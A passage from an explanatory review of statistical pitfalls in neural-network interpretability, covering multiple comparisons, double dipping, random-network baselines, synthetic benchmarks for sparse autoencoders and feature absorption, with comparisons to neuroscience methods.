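To test a sequence, Mackevicius and colleagues look for it in data held out from the fit. Suppose neurons A, B and C fire one step apart in the learned sequence, and fire at steps 10, 11 and 12 in the held-out data. Sliding the sequence along the data gives an overlap of 3 at step 10 and zero everywhere else. A null version shifts each neuron's activity within the sequence by a random amount, which might change the order to A, C, B. Its overlap with the same data is 1 at three steps and zero everywhere else. A real sequence therefore produces a few large overlaps among many small ones, so the distribution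 of overlaps is highly skewed. The sequence passes if its skewness exceeds that of nearly all the null versions.

This test does not change the held-out recording, so any slow drift affects the real and null sequences alike. It checks only the relative timing of the neurons, and passing it does not show that the brain uses the sequence.

### Episodes as the unit of evidence for agents

Because consecutive steps of a rollout are so similar, chance correlations between features can look highly significant. Suppose two unrelated features each have a correlation of 0.95 between one step and the next, fading steadily over longer gaps. For such signals, the correlation that arises by chance over n steps has a standard deviation of about:

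√((1 + 0.95²) / ((1 − 0.95²) n))

Over 1,000 steps, the correlation between two unrelated smooth recordings can have a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 0.03 for independent samples. At that level of smoothness, the 1,000 steps give about as precise an estimate of the correlation as 51 independent ones. An ordinary test, which treats every step as independent, would give a correlation of 0.2 a p-value below one in a billion, but about 15% of unrelated pairs would have a correlation at least that strong.

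Slow change can also produce false patterns in NMF. Suppose the activity of two units in an agent drifts evenly from (1, 0) to (0, 1) over each episode. NMF returns an "early" feature that fades and a "late" feature that grows, although only one thing changed, the agent's progress through the level. Each feature has a unit and a frame to itself, so by the argument from calcium imaging this is the only solution, and every run will return it.

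The episode is therefore the safest unit of evidence. Researchers should hold out whole episodes rather than random frames. They can test a feature's label by swapping the game records of different episodes, as Harris does with sessions. If a "coin" feature merely rises towards the end of every level, its activity in one episode will match the coin records of other episodes about as well as those of its own episode. Shifting an episode in time is riskier, because most games have a beginning and an end and so are not stationary.

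When a game generates its levels at random, researchers can use pseudosessions too, by drawing new coin positions from the generator. They cannot do this for a coin's visibility, because it depends on where the agent has gone. Animal experiments have the same problem when a stimulus depends on the animal's earlier actions. *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* (Harris and Miller, 2023) describes exact tests for such cases, which redraw the random events while taking those actions into account.

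Few interpretability studies appear to use controls of this kind, although researchers have tested feature names on held-out robot episodes and run null tests on untrained networks. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) does discuss phantom oscillations. It applies PCA to networks trained on arithmetic and nuclear physics, and argues that the resulting components differ from the typical phantom pattern, in which each component has its own frequency and the lowest frequencies explain the most variance. One of its patterns separates even from odd numbers of protons. This is persuasive because smoothness favours slow waves, and an even–odd split alternates as fast as possible.

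*the purposeful drunkard* describes the opposite experience. Its author and a colleague saw arcs in a PCA plot from a random sampling process and concluded that the process had a hidden bias. The author has also seen others plot activations from layer to layer and interpret similar arcs as two behaviours, one that grows with depth and one that peaks in the middle layers. In many networks each layer adds its output to a running total, so a random walk is a natural null model for such plots. Another commenter warns against dismissing every arc, since in a few systems the arc's turning point lined up with the midpoint of a network's development during training. To support this, a researcher would need to show that the turning point moves when that midpoint moves, since a plain random walk always turns halfway.

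## The dead salmon and the untrained network

A slow signal can cause a false result in a single test. Researchers can also get false results by running thousands of tests, even if each would be valid alone. The best-known demonstration is a brain scan of a dead salmon.

### The salmon scan

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. The photographs alternated with rest, and a standard analysis tested each voxel for a difference in signal between the two conditions. At a threshold of p < 0.001, 16 of the 8,064 voxels were significant, including a cluster inside the brain cavity.

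When there is no real effect, one test in a thousand gives a p-value below 0.001, so 8,064 tests should produce about eight false positives. The salmon scan had twice as many, probably in part because the analysis first blurred the images. This routine step gives neighbouring voxels similar noise, so false positives come in clumps, and some scans have none while others have far more than eight. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxel was significant, even at the very lenient level of 0.25.

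Many researchers at the time used a strict threshold and ignored small clusters instead of correcting for multiple comparisons. In a journal article with the same title, Bennett, Baird and colleagues cite simulations in which a threshold of p < 0.005 and a minimum cluster of ten voxels produced false positives in pure noise almost every time. They also checked the fMRI studies that five journals published in 2008 and found that 60% to 75% had made the correction, depending on the journal. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 studies had.

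### Thousands of features

SAEs raise the same problem. Suppose a researcher tests each of 32,768 features for a relationship with the sentiment of a text, and none of them has any. The expected number of features with p < 0.001 is:

32,768 × 0.001 ≈ 33

A researcher who looked only at these 33 could easily take them for sentiment features.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of any false positive below 5% would require a p-value below 0.05 / 32,768, or about 0.0000015, for each feature. Many real but weak relationships would miss that threshold.

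A more lenient approach limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the reported results. The usual procedure, from Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and reports the first k, using the largest k for which:

kth smallest p-value ≤ (k / m) q

Here m is the number of tests and q is the target rate. To report 100 of the 32,768 features at a target of 10%, the 100th p-value must be at most 0.0003. About ten features would fall below that threshold by chance alone, a tenth of the 100 reported.

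### Double dipping

Correcting for the number of tests does not prevent double dipping, in which researchers use the same data to select something and then to measure it. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, show how large the resulting error can be. They analysed scans of people judging whether pictured objects were animate or whether they were pleasant. They selected the voxels that differed between conditions in the whole recording before splitting it into a training half and a test half. They then tried to identify the type of object and the type of judgment in the test half.

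The researchers could identify both the type of judgment and the type of object with more than 90% accuracy. But when they replaced the scans with random numbers, accuracy was just as high. Once they selected voxels without using the test half, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the type of judgment also fell to chance, so double dipping had created that finding. Accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75% but remained significant, so double dipping had exaggerated a real effect.

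In a second example, Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B but not to D. They located the region by comparing A with D, correcting properly for multiple tests, and then compared A with B in the same data. The difference was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations. Some voxels at the edge of the region had been selected because noise had raised their response to A, and the same noise then made the response to A look stronger than the response to B.

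Of 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 57 contained at least one analysis of this kind. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that the main claims of those papers were wrong, because some of the errors may be small or affect only minor results.

The error is just as easy to make with features. Suppose a researcher averages each of 32,768 features over each of 100 game episodes, picks the one most correlated with the number of coins collected, and reports that correlation. Even if every feature is unrelated to coins and to the other features, the chosen feature will typically have a correlation of about 0.4, although its expected correlation in 100 new episodes is zero.

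### SAEs on untrained transformers

Fresh data and corrections protect against chance findings, but not against mistaking a property of the input for something the network learned. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, uses "circular" more broadly, for analyses that present existing knowledge as new discovery, and estimates that such analyses have affected more than three thousand studies. Rubinov proposes building the known facts into a benchmark model and checking whether that model already explains the claimed discovery. For a trained network, a natural benchmark is the same network with random weights.

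In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with Pythia, a family of open language models. They trained separate SAEs on five versions of each model. The versions differed in their weights and in their embeddings, the vectors that represent each token (a word or word fragment) at the input.

| Version | Weights of the layers | Embeddings |
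|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Step 0 | Random, as before training | Random, as before training |
| Re-randomised | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned weights | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned ones |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Random, as above | Learned |
| Control | Learned | A new random vector each time a token appears |

They sampled 100 features from each SAE and scored them automatically. A language model described each feature from examples of text that activated it. The model then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in new text were ones that activated the feature. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

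In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In many settings, the SAEs also reconstructed the activations of the randomised versions about as well as those of the trained one. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones.

Heap and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The first is that random layers preserve sparse structure that is already in the input. Suppose the input follows the linear mixing model, x = Dz + ε, where z contains a few active sources. Multiplying it by a random weight matrix W gives:

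Wx = (WD)z + Wε

This is the same model with a different mixing matrix, so we can still use an SAE to look for the sources. Real layers are not linear, but in a small simulation the structure was also still present after passing through a random network with a ReLU.

The second explanation is that random layers make activations sparser. When Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian noise, which has no sparse structure, through a random network, an SAE could describe the output with fewer active features than it needed for the input. They leave open which explanation matters more. The added sparsity alone can't explain the interpretability scores, because a description of the text can predict a feature's activity only if the feature depends on the text. The control supports this, since its features became nearly impossible to describe once the same token no longer had the same vector, even though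 its weights were fully trained.

The features did differ between the trained and randomised networks. In the randomised networks, a typical feature responded to one token or a handful of tokens. In the trained network, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of features for more abstract concepts. The interpretability score did not reflect this difference because a feature that responds to a single token is very easy to describe.

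The comparison with the salmon is imperfect because the salmon's active voxels were noise, and a statistical correction removed them. A feature for the word "coin" in a random network reflects a real property of the input, so more data will make it more statistically significant. Training did not create this feature, even though it can match a true source and reappear on every run.

It is unclear how far this applies to policy networks. Heap and colleagues mention earlier work on chess in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They suggest that language concepts often correspond to rare words, while a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare.

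### A test against random networks

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) got a similar result with a simple experiment. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through an untrained copy of the language model BERT and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several principal components correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier, or probe, predicted this better than chance on held-out sentences. This is probably because positive and negative reviews use different words, and even a random network gives different words different activations.

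Their remedy is to change the null hypothesis from "the probe is guessing" to "a random network would do as well". A researcher calculates a score T for the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, and then repeats the entire analysis on B copies with random weights. The p-value is:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least T) / (B + 1)

Méloux and colleagues applied this test to three sets of probes, using 20 random networks for each. For sentiment, every layer of trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. The third set used a Pythia model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random copies kept the learned embeddings, which contained some geographical information, but the final layers of the trained model still did significantly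 better.

The sentiment result does not show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a trained layer passes at the 5% level only if it beats all 20. Twenty networks are also too few to correct for testing several layers. A Bonferroni correction for 12 layers would require at least 239. Using that many is practical for probes, but much less so if each random network needs its own SAE.

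Méloux and colleagues call the test a very low bar. A method can pass it and still be unable to identify which of several incompatible explanations is correct. In a game, an untrained agent would play differently from a trained one and see different scenes, so researchers also have to give both networks the same observations. They can use those recorded from the trained agent.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

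Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised the SAE instead. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder contains the feature directions. They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen Decoder:** the directions are random and never change. The encoder learns as usual.
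- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it can turn by at most 37°.
- **Frozen Encoder:** the encoder's weights are random and never change. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

They tested these on two open language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. In the probing test, a classifier had to recognise a concept, such as a person's profession, from the single most relevant feature. In the editing test, they changed features to alter one fact about a subject but leave others intact, such as moving Paris to Japan while keeping French as its language. The table shows the results for one common type of SAE, BatchTopK.

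| SAE | Explained variance, Gemma | Probing, Gemma | Editing, Gemma | Explained variance, Llama | Probing, Llama | Editing, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

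Korznikov and colleagues say that on Gemma the baselines match full training on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). But they use the best baseline score for each measure. The probing score comes from the Frozen Decoder and the editing score from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, and no single baseline matched full training on every measure. Across all their comparisons, full training was significantly better in all 30 cases for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

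The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also less random than it sounds. Each of its directions can be written as:

d = 0.8 d₀ + 0.6 u

Here d₀ is the random starting direction, and u is any direction perpendicular to it. The layer in Gemma has 2,304 dimensions, so d₀ is almost perpendicular to any given feature, and u can point almost directly at that feature. The learned direction can therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 with the feature, whereas two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that these directions will almost never match a given feature exactly, but training can still bring them much closer to it than chance would.

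The Frozen Encoder is a stricter test of interpretability because the score depends on when a feature is active, which random encoder weights largely fix in advance. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, while the fully trained average was 0.90. Still, 30% is a lot of describable features for a random encoder.

The editing scores for Llama provide little evidence about any of the SAEs. Each score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would score 0.5 (0 on the first and 1 on the second), and even the fully trained SAE scored only 0.53.

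### What a matched score implies

If features from a random baseline score as well as features from a trained SAE, the score cannot certify that a feature is real. It also can't show that the feature is false. Bayes' rule makes this explicit:

odds after the score = odds before × (chance of the score if real / chance of the score if not)

Suppose 90% of real features and 85% of spurious ones pass some interpretability test. A pass then multiplies the odds that a feature is real by 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, which leaves them almost unchanged. Heap et al. and Korznikov et al. both say their results count against the measures, not against SAEs in general.

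Some of the measures are also too noisy to detect modest differences. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, evaluated one SAE five times on the same Gemma layer, changing only the random seed. On the single-feature probing test, a difference between two SAEs evaluated once each would have to be at least 0.035 to be reliable, which is larger than the gap between 0.69 and 0.72. A version of the test with 113 datasets instead of five needed a difference of only 0.004, so better measurement could reveal gaps that the usual test misses.

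Chanin also found that scores on two other standard measures can get worse as an SAE trains, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. One of these measures tests how well an SAE helps remove unwanted associations from a classifier, so AbsTopK's lower score on such a test is weak evidence against AbsTopK.

### Knockoffs

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* addresses the multiple comparisons directly with knockoffs, a statistical method for limiting the false discovery rate. It analyses an SAE with 32,768 features from a small Pythia model, using 4,096 texts from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The analysis has four steps:

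1. Keep the 512 most active features. This choice does not use the labels, so it is not double dipping.
2. Create a synthetic copy, or knockoff, of each feature. The knockoffs have the same correlations with each other and with the other features as the originals do, but the labels play no part in creating them.
3. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from all 1,024 originals and knockoffs. For each feature, calculate W, the size of the original's weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight.
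4. Select the features whose W is at least some threshold t.

If a feature adds nothing to what the others reveal about the label, its original and its knockoff are interchangeable, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features at or below −t therefore estimates how many useless features are at or above t. The method picks the smallest t for which:

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

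With q set to 10%, the threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed. The condition allows at most 11 features with a W of −0.158 or below, since (1 + 11)/129 is 9.3% and a twelfth would raise the ratio above 10%.

The guarantee limits the average share of false discoveries over many repetitions of the study, so the paper overstates it by suggesting that researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 are false. Even the guarantee on the average requires knockoffs with the right distribution. The paper draws them from a Gaussian, while SAE features are never negative and are often exactly zero, so the guarantee is at best approximate.

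The paper also describes the other 75% of the tested features as noise or spurious correlations. This does not follow, because a feature can also fail when there is too little data or when another feature carries the same information. The paper cites the classifier's 77.4% accuracy as further support, but measured it on the same texts used to fit the classifier. With 1,024 predictors and 4,096 texts, a linear classifier with no penalty on its weights would get about 72% right even if the labels were random.

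### Association with a label is not use

Even if the knockoff method worked perfectly, it would show only that the selected features carry information about whether a review is positive. People assign that label, and the test neither uses the model's output nor changes its activations. A feature for the word "awful" would therefore pass even if no later layer used it.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in brains. Researchers can decode the category of an object from activity in many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object. Language models likewise encode grammatical properties that their task does not require.

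Replacing the label with the network's own behaviour would help only partly. If an agent jumps when it sees a hazard, a feature for the hazard's shadow may predict the jump just as well. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend removing or changing the information and checking whether later computation changes as expected. If nothing changes, the network may still use the feature, because its later parts can partly compensate for a missing component.

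Interventions need the same statistical safeguards as correlations. A researcher who removes thousands of features one at a time should correct for the number of tests, choose features in one set of episodes, and measure their effects in another. Removing random directions of the same size would show how much damage any edit does.

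## Artificial activations with known features

Scores that random baselines can match do little to show whether a feature is a true source. Researchers can check this directly with artificial activations. They choose a list of features, mix them into activations, train an SAE on the result and compare its dictionary with the list. This kind of simulator is much simpler than NAOMi because it needs only the linear mixing model.

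### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation as:

x = Σ bᵢcᵢfᵢ

Here fᵢ is a direction of length 1, bᵢ is 1 when the feature is active and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is its strength, which varies randomly around 1. In one version, each feature is active on one input in 160, so the average input contains 20 features. Real features seem to include a long tail of rare ones, so in the other version the most common features appear on about one input in 16 and the rarest on one in 300,000, with the average input still containing about 20.

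They trained four types of SAE and gave each the correct number of features and the correct average number of active ones. TopK keeps exactly 20 features active on every input, while BatchTopK keeps an average of 20 active across a batch. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. A Matryoshka SAE must also reconstruct the input from the first part of its dictionary alone, which pushes common, general features to the front.

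As with ICA components, the best of many candidate matches looks fairly good by chance. The cosine similarity of two random directions in n dimensions has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, or 0.1 here. The largest of 3,200 such values is typically about 3.5 standard deviations above zero, so each feature's nearest match in a random dictionary would have a similarity of about 0.35. Korznikov and colleagues count a feature as recovered only if the similarity is above 0.8, which would practically never happen by chance.

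When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. JumpReLU and Matryoshka did about as badly, while TopK recovered 99.9%. When feature frequencies were long-tailed, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

A rough calculation shows how an SAE can reconstruct so well with the wrong features. The nearest of 3,200 random directions has a cosine similarity of 0.35 with the input, so subtracting its contribution removes 0.35², or about 12%, of the squared length. If the remainder behaves like another random vector, repeating this 20 times leaves 0.88²⁰, or about 8%. Twenty well-chosen random directions could explain about 92% of the variance even if none of them is a correct feature. An ordinary SAE picks its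 features in a single step and can't choose this well, but explaining 67% of the variance is still no evidence that it found the correct features.

TopK's success with equal frequencies shows that the activations contained enough information to find the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. Still, TopK and BatchTopK differ only in whether the limit applies to each input or to the average over inputs, and this small change in the training rule turned almost complete success into almost complete failure.

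On real activations from Gemma, TopK lost this advantage and scored about the same as its versions with frozen random parts. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that its lead was an artifact of the simple setup. They may be right, but TopK could have recovered more true features in Gemma without scoring higher, because those scores cannot establish that a feature is real.

### SynthSAEBench

Real features are also related to each other. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 features active at a time. Two-thirds of the features are arranged in hierarchies. For example, a "golden retriever" feature could be active only when "dog" is, and "dog" and "bird" could never be active together. Other features tend to occur together but don't have to. The feature directions also overlap. A typical feature's direction has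 an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its most similar neighbour, close to what the chance calculation predicts for this many random directions.

The recommended SAE has only 4,096 features, because a real SAE probably has fewer features than the model it describes. The main scores are:

- **Direction match:** the Hungarian method pairs learned directions with true ones, as it paired units from two spike sorters, and the score is the average absolute cosine similarity of the pairs.
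- **F1:** each learned feature serves as a detector for the true feature it matches best. With precision P and recall R, its score is 2PR/(P + R).
- **Uniqueness:** the number of different true features among those best matches, as a share of the dictionary.

The project's documentation, Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench*, gives these results for SAEs with an average of 25 active features:

| SAE | Explained variance | Direction match | F1 | Uniqueness |
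|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| BatchTopK | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| JumpReLU | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Standard (λ penalty) | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.83 |

The SAE that reconstructed the activations best was the worst at detecting the known features. Even the Matryoshka SAE did worse than simple classifiers trained with the correct labels; the classifiers had an average F1 of 0.97. The features were therefore easy to read from the activations, but the SAEs failed to isolate them.

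A matching-pursuit SAE selects the feature direction closest to the input, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the process on what remains. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso placed the same number of features in spaces of 256 to 1,536 dimensions. With fewer dimensions, and so more crowding, the other SAEs explained less variance, but the matching-pursuit SAE explained more, even though its direction match and F1 fell. They conclude that it was fitting superposition noise, the accidental overlaps between feature directions.

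The earlier calculation suggests how large this effect could be. In 256 dimensions, the nearest of 4,096 random directions has a similarity of about 0.23 with an input, and after 25 rounds random directions would explain about 73% of the variance. In 1,536 dimensions, the similarity falls to about 0.09 and the variance explained to about 19%. A flexible encoder can thus reconstruct crowded activations well with almost any dictionary.

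The ranking of the other types is less certain. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types on SynthSAEBench with their own settings, TopK again recovered directions best, but Matryoshka came last. They measured direction match slightly differently, but that seems unlikely to explain such a reversal. Training settings may matter as much as the type of SAE.

### Splitting, absorption and hedging

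Feature splitting divides a concept among several features. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for features that detect the first letter of a word in Gemma-2-2B. In one SAE, they found two features for words that start with L, one for the lower-case letter and one for the capital. They do not consider this a serious problem, since both features are easy to identify.

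In feature absorption, a general feature is inactive on some inputs it should cover, and a more specific feature is active instead. Another SAE had a feature for words that start with S, but on the word "short" only a feature specific to that word was active. The "short" feature's direction had a similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main feature's similarity. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Removing the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. After Chanin and colleagues took the "starts with S" part out of the feature's direction, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect.

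The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose two perpendicular directions, f₁ and f₂, stand for "starts with S" and "short". Representing the word "short" with two features of strength 1 gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature along f₁ + f₂ reconstructs the activation equally well with a strength of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41. Every language-model SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested showed absorption, and it was more common in larger and sparser SAEs.

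Feature hedging occurs when the dictionary is too small. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) trained an SAE with a single feature on activations with two true features, f₁ and f₂. f₂ occurred only with f₁, in 20% of the cases where f₁ occurred. The SAE should have learned f₁, but it learned a mixture with about a quarter as much f₂ as f₁, because the squared error is lowest for the direction f₁ + 0.24f₂.

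They saw signs of the same effect in Gemma. They added one feature to a trained SAE, continued training, and found that the new feature responded to links to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old feature that lost the most of this new direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links. Hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, but persisted even with 65,536. Enlarging an SAE reduces hedging but increases absorption.

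| Error in an SAE | Closest error in spike sorting | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | False split | A neuron is one cell, but "starts with L" may really be two features |
| Absorption | Missed spikes that the sorter assigned to another unit | The gaps follow the meaning of the input, not the timing of spikes |
| Hedging | False merge | The SAE mixes features that occur together, while a sorter mostly merges neurons whose spikes look alike |

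Absorption is the hardest of these to notice. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most, and if a feature for words that start with S misses "short", that word will never be among them. To catch this, they need to check recall by collecting words that start with S and counting how many the feature misses.

### Testing the usual scores against ground truth

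Known features also let researchers test the scores they use on real models. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five types on SynthSAEBench and added an "oracle" with the 4,096 most common true features and their exact strengths. A useful score should rank SAEs in roughly the same order as the direction match or F1 does.

The probing test, whose classifiers can use one feature or several, mostly passed. For true features common enough for the SAEs to learn, its rank correlation with direction match was between 0.48 and 0.87. However, with 16 features per classifier, the single-feature tasks can't separate good SAEs from mediocre ones, because nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 even though the SAEs' direction matches ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

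The two measures that can get worse as an SAE trains also failed this test. Spurious correlation removal starts with a biased classifier, for example one trained on data in which all doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers remove the features linked to gender. At the standard setting, the oracle scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 features removed, the measure's correlation with direction match was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. Targeted probe perturbation removes the features that matter most for one class and checks whether classifiers for other classes still work. Its correlation with direction match was −0.03 at the standard setting. Chanin recommends against using either measure.

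Comparing similar SAEs is even harder. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma, each from three random starting points. The differences between variants clearly exceeded training noise on only 7 of 34 measures, and four of those seven measured reconstruction, which is a poor guide to the features. On several other measures, a different variant scored best from each starting point. If a laboratory trained each variant only once, the variant it reported as best could easily have won by luck.

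Artificial activations contain no words, so Chanin could not use them to check automated interpretability scores or the test that edits facts about cities. The evidence that these scores track true features is therefore weaker than their wide use suggests.

### Board states and built-in algorithms

Some networks fall between artificial activations and language models because researchers know some of the features to look for. A model trained to predict moves in Othello receives only a list of moves, but those moves and the rules determine what is on every square. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues used nonlinear classifiers to recover the board from such a model's activations. Neel Nanda then showed that linear classifiers were enough if the squares were labelled "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white", and that editing the activations along the directions these classifiers found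 changed the model's moves.

In 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues scored SAEs on chess and Othello board states by checking how well their features detect facts such as "there is a knight on F3". The first-letter test in *A is for Absorption* applies the same idea to language, where a word's first letter is easy to check. Researchers later turned to SAEBench, a suite of tests for language models that includes the ones Chanin audited, and to fully artificial activations.

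A network need not represent the board state in the terms that a researcher chooses. A linear test on Othello with "black" and "white" as labels would have missed features that the model had. A low score can therefore mean that the researcher's list of features is wrong, and a high score, as with the film-review labels, does not show that the network uses the feature.

Researchers can also build the computation into the network. InterpBench (2024) contains small transformers trained so that particular components carry out the steps of a known algorithm, which makes it a good test for methods that look for those components. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say it isn't directly applicable to SAEs, and knowing which components carry out each step doesn't tell us which directions inside them are the features.

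### A matching direction that is never active

Even if an SAE feature's direction perfectly matches that of a known feature, it may not be active at the right time. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this on a tiny network that compresses 32 known features into 8 dimensions and then reconstructs them. The network kept the 22 most important features and dropped the rest.

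Bal trained an SAE with 128 directions, four of them active at a time, and matched each true feature to the closest direction, ignoring sign. All 22 true features had a match with a similarity of at least 0.90. But for two of them, the matching SAE feature was never active in 500 inputs that contained the true feature, so removing that SAE feature changed nothing. In a worse SAE with 13 active features, 18 true features had a match, and three of those matches were never active.

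The abstract gives a much higher figure, 77%, for the worse SAE. That figure comes from an earlier run and counts 17 of all 22 nearest matches, whether or not they were close. Bal names only one of the 17 as having a similarity above 0.90.

The cause in the re-run was pairs of features that pointed in opposite directions. True features 1 and 8 were almost exactly opposite, and the SAE had learned one direction for both. Its encoder allows only positive values, so the SAE feature was active for feature 1 and never for feature 8. Pushing the activations in reverse along that direction still controlled feature 8, moving its output 310 times as much as the average other output.

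All five inert matches in the two SAEs were of this kind, and a matching rule that took sign into account would have rejected them. The audit is therefore strong evidence against ignoring sign, but weaker evidence that correctly matched features often have no effect. A check on the language model GPT-2 was too small to settle whether they do, because only 7 of 83 concepts had a match above a looser threshold of 0.5, and one of those matches was never active.

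Similar directions are also poor evidence that one SAE feature influences another in a later layer. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that two earlier features can jointly activate a later one even if neither is similar to it in direction.

### Does the linear model make the test too easy?

Artificial activations follow the linear mixing model that an SAE assumes, so an SAE could do well on them and still fail on a network that represents concepts as curved surfaces or regions instead of directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly those features are correlated, and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to simulate.

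They reply that the test sets a minimum standard. If an SAE can't find the features when all of them are linear by construction, there is little reason to trust it on a language model. The test also weakens a common excuse for poor results, that real representations may not be linear, because SAEs show many of the same faults on data known to be linear.

This reply holds only if the artificial task is no harder than the real one. SynthSAEBench probably meets that condition, at least for crowding, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. The test by Korznikov and colleagues may not. It has one active feature for every five dimensions, compared with one for every 23 in SynthSAEBench, and its directions overlap far more. By the chance calculation, it would take more than 10⁶⁰ random directions in Gemma's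 2,304 dimensions before nearest neighbours reached a similarity of 0.35. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would be even harder because real features are correlated, but it would also be less crowded. Their result proves that good reconstruction can coexist with almost no recovery, but it is a poor estimate of how often that happens in real models.

Both simulators also draw every input independently, whereas consecutive steps of a game are similar. A minimum standard for policy networks would need features that change slowly over an episode.

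## Sparse autoencoders retrained on the same model

An SAE starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Researchers can therefore test SAEs the way ICASSO tests ICA, by running the method again from a new starting point and checking whether the same features come back. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seeds. In a pair with about 131,000 features per SAE, trained on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features in one SAE had a counterpart in the other.

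### Which features come back

Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian method to pair the features of two SAEs, once by the similarity of their encoder weights and once by that of their decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

They worked out this rule on two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on a layer of Pythia-160M with the same data in the same order. The similarities fell into a high group and a low group, and 42% of the features were shared. Chance matches are not a concern because, in the layer's 768 dimensions, the nearest of 32,768 random directions to a given feature would have a similarity of only about 0.15.

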